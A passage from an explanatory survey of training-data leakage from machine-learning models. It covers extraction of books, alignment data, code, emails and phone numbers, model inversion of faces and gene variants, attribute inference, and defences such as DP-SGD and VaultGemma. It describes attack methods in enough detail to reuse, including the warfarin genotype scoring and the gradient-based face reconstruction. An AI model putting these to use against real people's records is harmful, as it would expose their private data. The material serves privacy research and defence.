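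Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. By that standard, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama would reproduce within 100,000 tries might matter more than the 68.5% it memorized. A court would also have to decide how many tries extraction can take and still count as straightforward.

### Leaks in different words

Developers train a chatbot in two broad stages, first on general text (pretraining) and then on example questions and answers, which are often expensive to collect. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered much of this second dataset from open models. They used the special markers that show a chat model where a user's message begins, which developers usually introduce only in the second stage. When they gave OLMo 2 13B only the opening markers, it wrote a question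 and an answer, often very close to a pair in the training set.

Counting matching characters made the leak look negligible, because changing the numbers in a multiple-choice question sharply lowers the matching score. Barbero and colleagues therefore compared embeddings of the generated and original texts and counted a similarity of at least 0.95 as a match. They conclude that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of the leaked data.

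That conclusion is less certain than the book results. Many school math questions follow the same pattern, so a model could write one that closely resembles a training question without having memorized it. Comparing the generated questions with similar ones outside the training set would show how often this happens.

The extracted data was useful for training. Barbero and colleagues used about 930,000 generated examples to train a smaller OLMo model. On most tests, it scored about as well as a model trained on the original data, but on a test of following instructions it scored 50%, compared with 66% for the model trained on the original data.

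Researchers also found exact copies of questions used in reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers but does not directly teach a model to reproduce the questions. After this training, the probability of the model producing some questions had risen about a million times, from 10^−11 to 10^−5.

A model can leak code from its training data without copying the text, since two programs can do the same thing in different ways. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave models the first line of a function from their training data and some of the code before it, and let them write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as memorized if at least 80% of the results agreed, the wording differed, and a version of the model from before it trained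 on that code failed the same test.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. Checking the wording would have missed more than 90% of the functions that the agent's tests flagged. The earlier version of the model serves the same purpose as comparison text, since it shows what a similar model could work out without this training. But the earlier version had already been trained on some of the same or similar functions, so the test may have missed cases of memorization.

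### Repetition, model size and prompt length

In 2023, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found that models reproduced more of their training text when the model was larger, when the text appeared more often in the training data and when the prompt was longer.

Each time a passage appears in training, the model's weights change to make the passage's tokens a little more likely. For a 50-token passage, raising the average probability per token from 90% to 98% raises the probability of the whole passage from 0.5% to 36%. A few more repetitions in training can therefore make the model output a passage much more often.

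Recent studies provide less direct evidence that repetition increases memorization. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to reproduce examples that existed in several versions or resembled text from earlier stages of training. Meeus and colleagues found more memorization of functions with many similar variants in the training data. Neither finding comes from an experiment that varied only the number of repetitions, so other features of the repeated text may have contributed.

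There is stronger evidence that larger models memorize more. In Cooper, Lemley and colleagues' tests on *The Great Gatsby*, the number of extractable passages rose from 240 (about 2% of the overlapping passages tested) for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights to 4,324 (39%) for the version with 70 billion. Better general prediction probably doesn't explain the trend, because larger OLMo 2 models also reproduced more training passages while their matches on newer Wikipedia articles stayed near zero. For code, functional memorization was 20–70% higher in the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model than in the 7-billion-weight one.

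Longer prompts probably help because they narrow down which passage the model should continue. The tests of Llama and OLMo 2 on books and Wikipedia all used 50-token prompts, so they do not show how much prompt length matters for those models.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

Personal details are much shorter than book passages, and an attacker may know the text on both sides of them. Knowing both sides matters for diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. Unlike ordinary language models, they can use the text after a blank as well as the text before it.

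Luo, Yu and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an ordinary model on the same data, each with 1.1 billion weights, and then trained both for one pass over emails from the energy company Enron. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and counted how many of these addresses and numbers it had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 tries. With 3,000 prompts of each kind, the count was 213 email addresses and 5 phone numbers for the ordinary model, and 16 addresses and no phone numbers for the diffusion model.

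LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, reproduced 179 addresses and 23 phone numbers when it filled in one token at a time, but only 9 addresses and 7 phone numbers when it filled in all the blanks at once. Filling in one token at a time reproduces more memorized text because each correct token is a clue to the next.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, argue that testing a model by giving it only the preceding text understates the risk. They consider an attacker who obtains a redacted copy of the training data, for example after a court orders its release, and asks the model to fill in the redacted parts. They trained several models for five passes over 10,000 Enron emails. The table shows the share of details each model recovered exactly.

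| Model | Text the attacker used | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B before Enron training | Everything around the detail | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| LLaDA-8B | Text before the detail | 16.3% | – |
| LLaDA-8B | Everything around the detail | 40.5% | 28.9% |
| Dream-7B, another diffusion model | Text before the detail | 2.9% | – |
| Dream-7B | Everything around the detail | 10.8% | 35.8% |
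| Llama-2-7B, an ordinary model | Text before the detail | 35.9% | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Text before the detail, with the text after it used to choose among 16 guesses | 49.9% | – |

A hospital that trained a model on its notes and later published a redacted version of those notes could expose some of the details it had removed. Using a diffusion model would not prevent this, although it leaked fewer email addresses than the ordinary model.

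Memorization may not explain all of the rise from 1.4% to 40.5%, which Wang and Asokan take as proof that LLaDA had memorized the addresses. The training would also have taught the model how Enron formed its addresses, so it could build one from a name in the email. Testing the trained model on Enron emails left out of the training set would show how much of the rise this explains. The phone numbers are better evidence of memorization, since nobody can work out a person's number from their name.

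After further training on general questions and answers, LLaDA still recovered Enron details. It produced fewer email addresses than before, but about as many phone numbers in most of the tests. Neither study measured names. A test for names would need a careful comparison, because a model can often guess a common first name without having memorized it.

### Conversations used for training

Companies that train on users' conversations might expose what those users typed. Barbero and colleagues' method makes an open model write messages like those in its training set, and that set could include real users' questions. The method requires control over the markers around a message, which commercial services normally don't give users.

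Wang and Asokan trained two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, on 10,000 pairs of questions and answers, then prompted them with each answer to recover the question. LLaDA recovered 3.4% of the questions exactly, and Dream recovered 1.8%. Given the questions, both models recovered about 10% of the answers.

Wang and Asokan conclude that someone with a model's answer could recover the question that prompted it. They tested only question-answer pairs from the training data, so their results do not show that this works for new conversations. Some questions may also be easy to guess from their answers without memorization, as the work on recovering prompts from generated text found. A comparison with unseen pairs would distinguish memorization from guessing. There is little public evidence on how often a commercial model trained on real conversations reproduces a user's name, contact details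 or diagnosis.

### From famous books to private records

The results on famous books probably exaggerate the risk that pretraining poses to most private records. Popular novels exist online in many copies, and other pages quote them, so a model may train on the same sentences hundreds of times. The weak results for *The Duchess War* and *Killer Instinct* suggest that many published books are much less exposed to extraction. If the patient from earlier had mentioned taking lithium in a single forum post, a model would probably have trained on that post only once or a few times and would be unlikely to repeat it word for word.

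Fine-tuning can remove that protection, because an organisation may train on the same small set of records several times. Private details are also short, so a model can expose them with weaker memorization than a long passage requires. A model has a 1% chance of producing a 10-token email address if it gives each token a probability of about 63%, while a 50-token passage needs about 91% per token for the same chance.

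An attacker also has to recognise the right answer. A publisher can check extracted text against the book, but someone looking for an unknown address may not be able to tell a real one from an invented one. When Wang and Asokan gave LLaDA 50 tokens of an email and let it fill in the other 50, between 19% and 34% of the addresses it produced were genuine, depending on which part of the email they showed. An attacker could check an address by sending a message to it, but a diagnosis the model attributes to a named patient is much harder to verify. Even an invented diagnosis could harm the patient.

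## Reconstructing images and personal attributes

A network that recognises faces or recommends drug doses outputs only a name or a number, so it cannot write out parts of its training data as a language model can. An attacker can still search for the input that best fits the output. Researchers call this model inversion, though they have used the name for several different attacks.

### From a drug dose to a gene

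*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the attack against a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The model adds up contributions from a patient's age, height, other medicines and variants of two genes. The attacker has the model, the patient's actual dose and some background details, and tries to infer the patient's variant of one of these genes, VKORC1.

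If the variant is the only thing missing from the patient's record, the attacker fills in each possible variant v in turn, runs the model and computes

score(v) = P(y | f(x_v)) × P(v).

Here x_v is the completed record, f(x_v) is the dose the model recommends for it, y is the patient's actual dose, and P(v) is how common the variant is. The table shows an example with invented numbers, in which the patient takes 3.2 mg a day and the model is typically wrong by 1 mg.

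| Variant | How common | Recommended dose | Fit with the actual dose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 40% | 6.0 mg | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| A/G | 35% | 4.5 mg | 0.43 | 0.150 |
| A/A | 25% | 3.0 mg | 0.98 | 0.245 |

A/A is the rarest variant, but it now has a probability of 61%.

On the 2,644 patients whose records trained the real model, the attack guessed the gene variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. A model trained specifically to predict the gene was only about five points more accurate than the attack. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant.

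### From a name to a face

Trying every possibility works for a gene with three variants but not for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), used gradient descent instead. They started with a blank image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to reduce

c(x) = 1 − f_name(x),

where f_name(x) is the classifier's confidence that image x shows the named person.

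The attacked classifiers were trained on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Paid workers compared each reconstruction with five photographs and either picked the matching person or answered that the person was not there. The photographs of the target were not from the training set, so the workers had to recognise the person rather than a particular picture. For the simplest classifier, they were right 75% of the time, and when the target was present they picked the right person up to 87% of the time. Random guessing among the six answers would be right 17% of the time.

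The simplest classifier has no hidden layers and stores one weight per pixel for each person, so its weights already form a rough picture of each face. Reconstructions from the two classifiers with hidden layers were fainter or blurrier.

### Searching only among realistic faces

In a deep network, many patterns that look like noise to a person can produce high confidence. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *The Secret Revealer* (2020), avoided these patterns by adding a generative model. An image generator G, trained on public photographs, turns a short list of numbers w into a realistic face. The attacker searches for the best w instead of adjusting pixels directly. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the general form of these attacks as

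w* = argmin_w [−log P(y | G(w)) + λ L_prior(w)],

where P(y | G(w)) is the target model's probability that the generated face belongs to person y. L_prior penalises unrealistic faces, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

The reconstructed faces now look realistic but may not show the right person, because the generator adds plausible skin, hair and lighting whether or not the target model contains any information about them. A reconstruction could therefore resemble a training photograph, show the person's general appearance or be a face that came only from the generator. The target model's confidence cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because the search was designed to maximise it.

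### Checking whether it is the right face

Researchers usually check reconstructions with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. Ho and colleagues instead showed Gemini 2.0 each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the target and asked whether all five images showed the same person. In a test on real photographs, Gemini classified 94% of matches and 4% of non-matches as the same person.

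The table shows some of their results on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people. PPA and IFGMI are recent attacks, and ResNet18 and MaxViT are image classifier designs.

| Attack | Target model | Images used to train the generator | Success according to the second classifier | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | ResNet18 | Photographs | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| PPA | MaxViT | Photographs | 79.5% | 30.2% |
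| IFGMI | ResNet18 | Photographs | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IFGMI | ResNet18 | Faces in artworks | 72.5% | 1.6% |

The second classifier makes many of the same mistakes as the target model. In one test, it accepted 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. When Ho and colleagues gave it real photographs of strangers with randomly assigned names, it accepted only 0.9%. The search had evidently found patterns that fool both classifiers without making the face look right.

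The last two rows show how much an attack's success depends on the generator. With the same attack and target model, switching the generator from photographs to artworks reduced success to 1.6%, which is below the rate at which Gemini wrongly matches real strangers. The classifier still contained just as much information about the people, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is safe. An attacker with more suitable public images might succeed. However, across all 27 combinations of attack, model and data that Ho and colleagues checked, success never reached 80% as judged by Gemini.

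Gemini's test cannot distinguish a copy of a training photograph from a new picture of the same person. Either would expose that person in a face classifier, while a picture of a typical beagle in a dog-breed classifier exposes nobody.

### Three kinds of reconstruction

Recovering a person's general appearance is a different problem from recovering one particular image.

| Target | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker tries to recover |
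|---|---|---|
| Classifier or vision-language model | A name and access to the model | The general appearance of that person |
| Hidden features of an image network | The features computed from one image | That image, whether or not it was in the training data |
| Image generator | A caption | The training image that went with it |

*Robust Privacy* (2026) uses the term "model inversion" only for reconstructing representative training samples. It calls the warfarin attack attribute inference, because that attack fills in one missing fact about a person.

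Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four of these models to name the person in a photograph. They then used each model's weights and a public face generator to search for a face that would make the model give a chosen name.

Not every token in a name helps the search. After "Candace Cameron", a model can predict "Bure" from the words alone, so that token reveals little about her face. Nguyen and colleagues gave more weight to tokens for which the model's attention to the image was stronger. On one model, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, 61.0% of reconstructions passed a test like Ho and colleagues', compared with 59.2% when all tokens counted equally and 44.3% when the search handled one token at a time.

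Human judges accepted between 53% and 61% of the reconstructions. The most convincing result comes from CelebA, a set of photographs without names. Nguyen and colleagues invented names for 1,000 of the people in it, so the model could only have learned which name went with which face during fine-tuning. The judges accepted 61.2% of these reconstructions. Nguyen and colleagues also reconstructed images of celebrities from the public version of LLaVA, without fine-tuning it. The examples they show resemble the training photographs but are too few to show how often the attack works.

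An attacker who intercepts an image network's features h can search for an image x that minimises ‖φ(x) − h‖², where φ is the part of the network that computed h. This resembles the attacks on language models' hidden states, but images have no vocabulary of tokens to test one by one. Each feature can also depend on many pixels, and later layers may discard fine detail. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) cites He and colleagues, who partly reconstructed inputs from such features but had much less success with deeper layers.

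A decoder can also learn to turn features back into images. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on public images and their features. They report that it recovers details such as an object's colour and orientation remarkably well. Like the face generator, such a decoder fills in whatever the features leave out, so a sharp image may include details that were not in the original.

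**Copies from an image generator.** Image generators can reproduce training images. In 2023, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion with the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in its training data. They generated 500 images per caption and looked for captions that repeatedly produced almost the same image, since a generator normally produces a different one each time. They found about 100 near-copies of training images, or roughly one per 3,500 captions. The rate would probably be much lower for images that appeared only once in the training data. This kind of leak is easier to confirm than a reconstructed face because researchers can compare a near-copy with the original pixel by pixel.

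### When a correct guess is not a leak

Most of the warfarin attack's success in guessing VKORC1 came from the way the gene affects warfarin doses in everyone, whether or not their records were in the training data. The attack was only three points more accurate on patients in the training data than on other patients.

Ten researchers, including Cynthia Dwork, who introduced differential privacy, argued in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that guesses of this kind do not violate privacy. In their example, medical studies done before a smoker was born did not violate his privacy, even though anyone can infer from them that he has a higher risk of cancer. They were defending the privacy protections of the US census against a paper that had used census data to predict people's ethnicity from their names and addresses.

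*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) cites a contrary view from Graham Cormode, who considers it a privacy risk when a model lets someone guess a person's private details more accurately, whether or not that person was in the training data. An insurer could act on a correct guess about a patient's genes even if the model never trained on that patient's record. But a patient deciding whether to let a hospital train on their record needs to know how much including it would change the risk.

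Researchers can measure this difference by making the same guess with a model trained without the record. Meehan and colleagues did this with ImageNet photographs, training one model on set A and another on set B. They cropped a photograph from set A to show only the background. They then found the public images whose features were closest to those of the crop, and used their labels to guess the missing object.

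A patch of water suggests a waterbird to any model that has learned from enough photographs. In one case, though, the model that had trained on the photograph led to the right answer, a black swan. From a patch of water in a photograph that the model had not seen, they could infer only some kind of waterbird. The amount of memorization is

accuracy with model A − accuracy with model B,

with both measured on photographs from set A. Meehan and colleagues found memorization even in models trained on half of ImageNet. It could keep growing with more passes over the data while the usual measures of a model's quality showed no sign of overfitting.

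*Captured by Captions* (2025) describes an extension of this test to models that match images with text. The tester uses the caption of a training image to retrieve similar public images, then counts how many objects from the original appear in them. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) makes a related comparison for synthetic data, artificial records meant to replace real ones. It guesses missing attributes from the synthetic records and compares the results with a baseline learned from a separate dataset.

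### What a model adds to a guess about a person

Jayaraman and Evans tried to identify Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records. They compared attackers who had a trained model with attackers who had only some other records from the same population. Each attacker picked the 100 patients they considered most likely to be Hispanic, and the table shows how many of those patients were Hispanic.

| Other records the attacker has | No model | Model's outputs | Model's weights |
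|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

Having the model's weights doubled the number of correct guesses about ethnicity for an attacker with 50 records, but having the model made almost no difference for an attacker with 5,000. The attack on the weights looks for neurons whose activity is correlated with ethnicity, and someone who knows little about the population can use it to infer people's ethnicity.

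Jayaraman and Evans then looked for patients whom the model exposed despite a misleading population pattern. On average, the attack on the weights correctly identified about 39 Hispanic patients whom an attacker without the model would have thought unlikely to be Hispanic. When they removed those patients' records and retrained the model, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, so the leak did not require those patients' own records. Retraining also exposed about 11 new patients, so the other 16 may not have been exposed by their own records either.

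Some attacks depend on a person's own record being in the training data. In a 2015 study, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked published decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of questions. The trees were trained on survey data that included questions about infidelity and pornography. The hosting service, BigML, also published how many respondents had followed each path through a tree. If only one person fits a path, that count can reveal their answer. The attack produced no false positives for people in the training data but was much less precise for everyone else.

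Averages can also understate the risk to some groups. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) studies attackers who first find the groups whose attributes are easiest to infer. It compares the attackers' results with guesses made without the attack for similarly chosen groups.

### Protections

The simplest defence against face reconstruction is to round the model's confidence scores. An attacker without the weights estimates the gradient by changing pixels slightly and seeing how the score changes, and rounding hides small changes in the score. When Fredrikson and colleagues rounded scores to the nearest 0.05, their attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image at all. Rounding this coarsely usually leaves the top-ranked name unchanged.

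They did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding, and later researchers developed attacks that need only the predicted name. Rounding also does not protect against an attacker who has the model's weights.

For the decision trees, moving the sensitive question to the top of the tree reduced the attack's accuracy to one percentage point above guessing. The tree's own predictions were also most accurate with the question there, so in this case the protection did not reduce the tree's accuracy.

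Other defences train the network to discard details of the input. Ho and colleagues describe MID, which adds a penalty for mutual information, a measure of how much the output reveals about the input:

training loss = prediction error + β × I(input; output).

A larger β removes more detail but eventually makes predictions worse. BiDO, a similar method, removes information about the input from the network's hidden features while keeping information about the correct label. Neither method can remove all information about the input, because a face classifier must keep whatever distinguishes one person from another.

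Almost all studies measure attack success with a second classifier, which makes it hard to tell how well these methods work. By that measure, MaxViT was 12 points safer than ResNet18 in the earlier table, but it was slightly more exposed when Gemini was used as the evaluator. A reported drop in attack success after training with MID or BiDO could be just as misleading.

Removing exposed records did not make the attack less precise in Jayaraman and Evans's experiments either. An attacker with 500 records and the model's weights had a precision of 52% before the removal and 54% after. In the warfarin study, differentially private training protected patients' VKORC1 genotypes only at settings that raised the risk of death or other harm in simulated trials, by up to 26% compared with standard dosing.

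For models that match images with text, *Captured by Captions* reports that its methods reduced memorization without making the model perform worse. Earlier methods had reduced performance.

*Robust Privacy* proposes defending a model in use by keeping its answer the same across a range of similar inputs. If a model recommended the same warfarin dose for two gene variants, the dose could not reveal which one a patient had. This defence would suit models whose answers can be approximate, but the wrong dose of warfarin can cause a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding.

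## Limiting what a model retains about its training data

A developer can limit how much any one training record affects a model's weights, whereas rounding the model's outputs or filtering its replies leaves memorized data in the weights. Differentially private training guarantees that including a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small failure term δ. Removing duplicates, deleting personal details and unlearning are less demanding, but they usually don't guarantee such a limit.

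### Clipping gradients and adding noise

In ordinary training, the developer computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that example. The developer then updates the weights using the average of these gradients. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and therefore a large effect on the model.

DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, limits that mark. At each step, the developer:

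1. Picks examples at random, giving each the same small chance of selection.
2. Computes each example's gradient separately and shortens any that is longer than a limit, C.
3. Adds up the shortened gradients.
4. Adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum.
5. Divides by the expected batch size, B, and updates the weights.
6. Adds the step's privacy cost to a running total, which must not exceed the chosen ε.

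Steps 2 to 5 amount to

update = (1/B) × [Σ g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + σC × z],

where g_i is the gradient of example i, ‖g_i‖ is its length, and z is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve.

Suppose a model has two weights, the batch has two records, and C and σ are both 1.

| | Record A | Record B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0) | (3.6, 4) |
| Length | 5 | 0.6 | |
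| After clipping | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) |

If the noise is (−0.5, 0.9), the noisy sum is (0.7, 1.7), and dividing by two gives (0.35, 0.85). Without record A, the clipped sum would have been (0.6, 0), which is 1 away from the actual clipped sum of (1.2, 0.8). No record can shift the clipped sum by more than C, however unusual it is. The noise typically moves each number by about C too, so someone who sees (0.7, 1.7) cannot be confident that record A was in the batch.

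The sum of the gradients grows with the batch, while the noise stays the same size. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the language model of that name, which Google trained this way with batches of about 518,000 examples and a σ of 0.61. The noise on the model's one billion weights has a combined length of about 19,400 × C. If all the clipped gradients in a batch pointed the same way, their sum could be up to 518,000 × C long. If they pointed in unrelated directions, it would be at most about 720 × C, much shorter than the noise. The model therefore learns mainly what many examples have in common.

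In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) treat it as unavoidable that noise outweighs the gradients in large models. Training can still work because the gradients are concentrated in a few directions, while the noise is spread over all of them.

VaultGemma's training data is protected by both added noise and random selection. Noise with a σ of 0.61 would not hide a record by itself, because a clipped gradient can be longer than the typical noise in its direction. But each training sequence had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch, and an observer would not know which batches contained it.

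Adding up the worst-case privacy loss for each of VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps would greatly overstate the total ε, so developers use accounting software that tracks how the losses from many random steps combine. Privacy losses also add up across models. Three models trained on the same patients' data at ε = 2 each have a combined ε of up to 6, which raises the factor e^ε from 7.4 to about 400.

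### The limit on membership tests

The definition of differential privacy directly limits how well anyone can test whether a record was in the training data. Let S be the set of finished models for which a test answers "member". The test's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that training with the record produces a model in S. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that training without the record does. The definition applies to every set of results, including S, so

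TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying it to the models for which the test answers "not a member" gives a further limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ.

The table shows the highest true positive rate that both limits allow when δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | e^ε | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
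| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 2, an insurer who initially sees a 1% chance that a patient was in a hospital's training data can raise that estimate to at most about 7%, however good the test is. At ε = 8, the limit is about 97%, so the guarantee barely restricts what the insurer can infer.

### Why a large ε can still protect

A differential privacy guarantee can protect well against extraction even when it is useless against membership tests. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record has a one in ten million chance of outputting the last seven digits of the patient's phone number. Training on that record at ε = 8 can raise the chance to at most about 0.03%, plus δ. The guarantee is much weaker for a secret that is easy to guess, such as which of two drugs the patient takes.

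Real attackers also have less information than the guarantee assumes. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every other training record and, under the usual accounting, sees every noisy update. An outsider normally sees only the finished model or its answers. The accounting also covers the most exposed record possible, while a typical patient's record is less exposed because it resembles many others.

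These reasons explain good results at large ε, but they do not guarantee them. A new attack could do better, up to whatever the bound allows.

### One record or one person

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's engineers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. In announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

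If the patient from earlier mentioned lithium in a single short forum post, the guarantee covers that post. It is far weaker for someone who described an illness in a long blog. Copies also weaken it, because the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies, the combined ε is up to 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million.

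Sinha and McKenna say it would be better to protect each user when developers know which data belongs to whom. A hospital could do this by clipping each patient's combined contribution instead of each note's. Hiding a patient's whole contribution usually takes more noise relative to the data than hiding a single note. On the open web, nobody has a reliable list of which pages concern which person.

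### Private pretraining

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with one billion weights. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as its earlier model Gemma 2, and VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10^−10. Ideally, δ would be less than one divided by the number of training sequences (about 12.7 billion), but this bound is slightly higher.

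Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues checked the model for memorization by running the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. They found no exact matches and no near matches (differing by up to 10%), while all the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with had reproduced some training text. Finding no matches in a million random passages suggests that the true rate on this test is below about three in a million. It does not rule out passages that the model would reproduce only after many random tries.

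The next table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and a 2019 OpenAI model. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues say this matches the quality of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also benefited from a newer training method.

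In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 50.3% for a two-billion-weight Gemma 2 trained on the same data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the real articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

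A privately trained model can produce errors in place of what it failed to learn. In other experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise from private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones. A medical model could therefore make a confident but false statement about a drug.

### Private fine-tuning

Many developers apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on their own records. This takes much less computation than also using it in pretraining, but it protects only those records. Anything the model memorized in pretraining stays in the weights. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

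Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured what it does protect. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to 75,000 other training examples, repeating each address or number between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four small models for three passes over the data. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

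Another experiment used the same 50 details and Gemma-2-2B, and varied only the number of repetitions. After ordinary fine-tuning, none of the details were extracted with one copy of each, 36% with five copies, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

The table shows how many copies it took before each model revealed at least half of the details, and each model's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Random guessing on that task scores about 33%.

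| Model | Copies needed: ordinary | Copies needed: clipping only | Copies needed: ε = 5 | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: clipping only | Accuracy: ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Over 50 | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Over 50 | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Over 50 | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Over 50 | Over 50 | Over 50 | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

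Noor and colleagues extracted none of the details after training with DP-SGD, at any number of copies they tested, even with ten random tries each. The formal guarantee at ε = 5 is worthless for a detail in 50 records, because the combined ε is up to 250. The only evidence of protection in this case is experimental.

Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, but it did not reliably limit extraction. It delayed extraction from Llama, yet on Gemma-3-1B it raised the share of details extracted, among those that appeared 50 times, from 61.7% to 83.3%. Private pretraining did not protect records used in later fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times could be extracted from VaultGemma.

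The accuracy losses are probably larger than private fine-tuning requires. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 for every method to keep the comparison fair, but DP-SGD needs large batches to make the gradients stand out from the noise. Sinha and McKenna advise using a much smaller model and much larger batches than in ordinary training. The small batches may also have made the privacy results look better, because a model that learns little from its training data can leak little of it.

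The noise that keeps a model from memorizing a phone number also keeps it from learning a rare fact. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. At ε = 30, the model learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none. VaultGemma, trained on trillions of tokens, learned many facts at ε = 2, so these thresholds depend on the size of the dataset. A hospital with a few thousand notes is closer to the small experiment, and a drug interaction mentioned in only five of them would be hard for its model to learn with differential privacy.

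Common measures of quality can miss this loss. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy and 31.6% were correct with it at ε = 8. The original model, which had not seen the articles, scored 32.9%. On their science articles, the private models often predicted the text better than the non-private one but wrote less accurately.

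Developers can reduce the accuracy lost to differentially private training by choosing better public data for pretraining. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a differentially private method for finding the mixture of public sources that best suits the private records. On Enron emails at ε = 1, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 15.6% compared with the baselines.

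### Cheaper measures

**Removing duplicates.** Noor and colleagues' repetition experiment suggests that cutting ten copies of a detail to one would have lowered extraction from 90% to zero. But software that removes identical passages will leave the same phone number at the bottom of 50 different emails. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that near-copies of a text should also count as training data, because the model was trained on their content. Training for several passes over the data also repeats every record, even if the developer has removed duplicates. A single copy can be enough for a membership test, even if nobody can extract it.

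**Removing personal details.** A model cannot memorize a phone number that was removed from the data before training. Detectors are good at finding details with a fixed format, but they can miss nicknames, unusual spellings and facts that identify someone only in combination. For example, a note about the only patient taking lithium in a small village identifies that person without a name. Google filtered certain personal information out of Gemma 2's training data to reduce risk, but the filter does not guarantee a limit on what remains.

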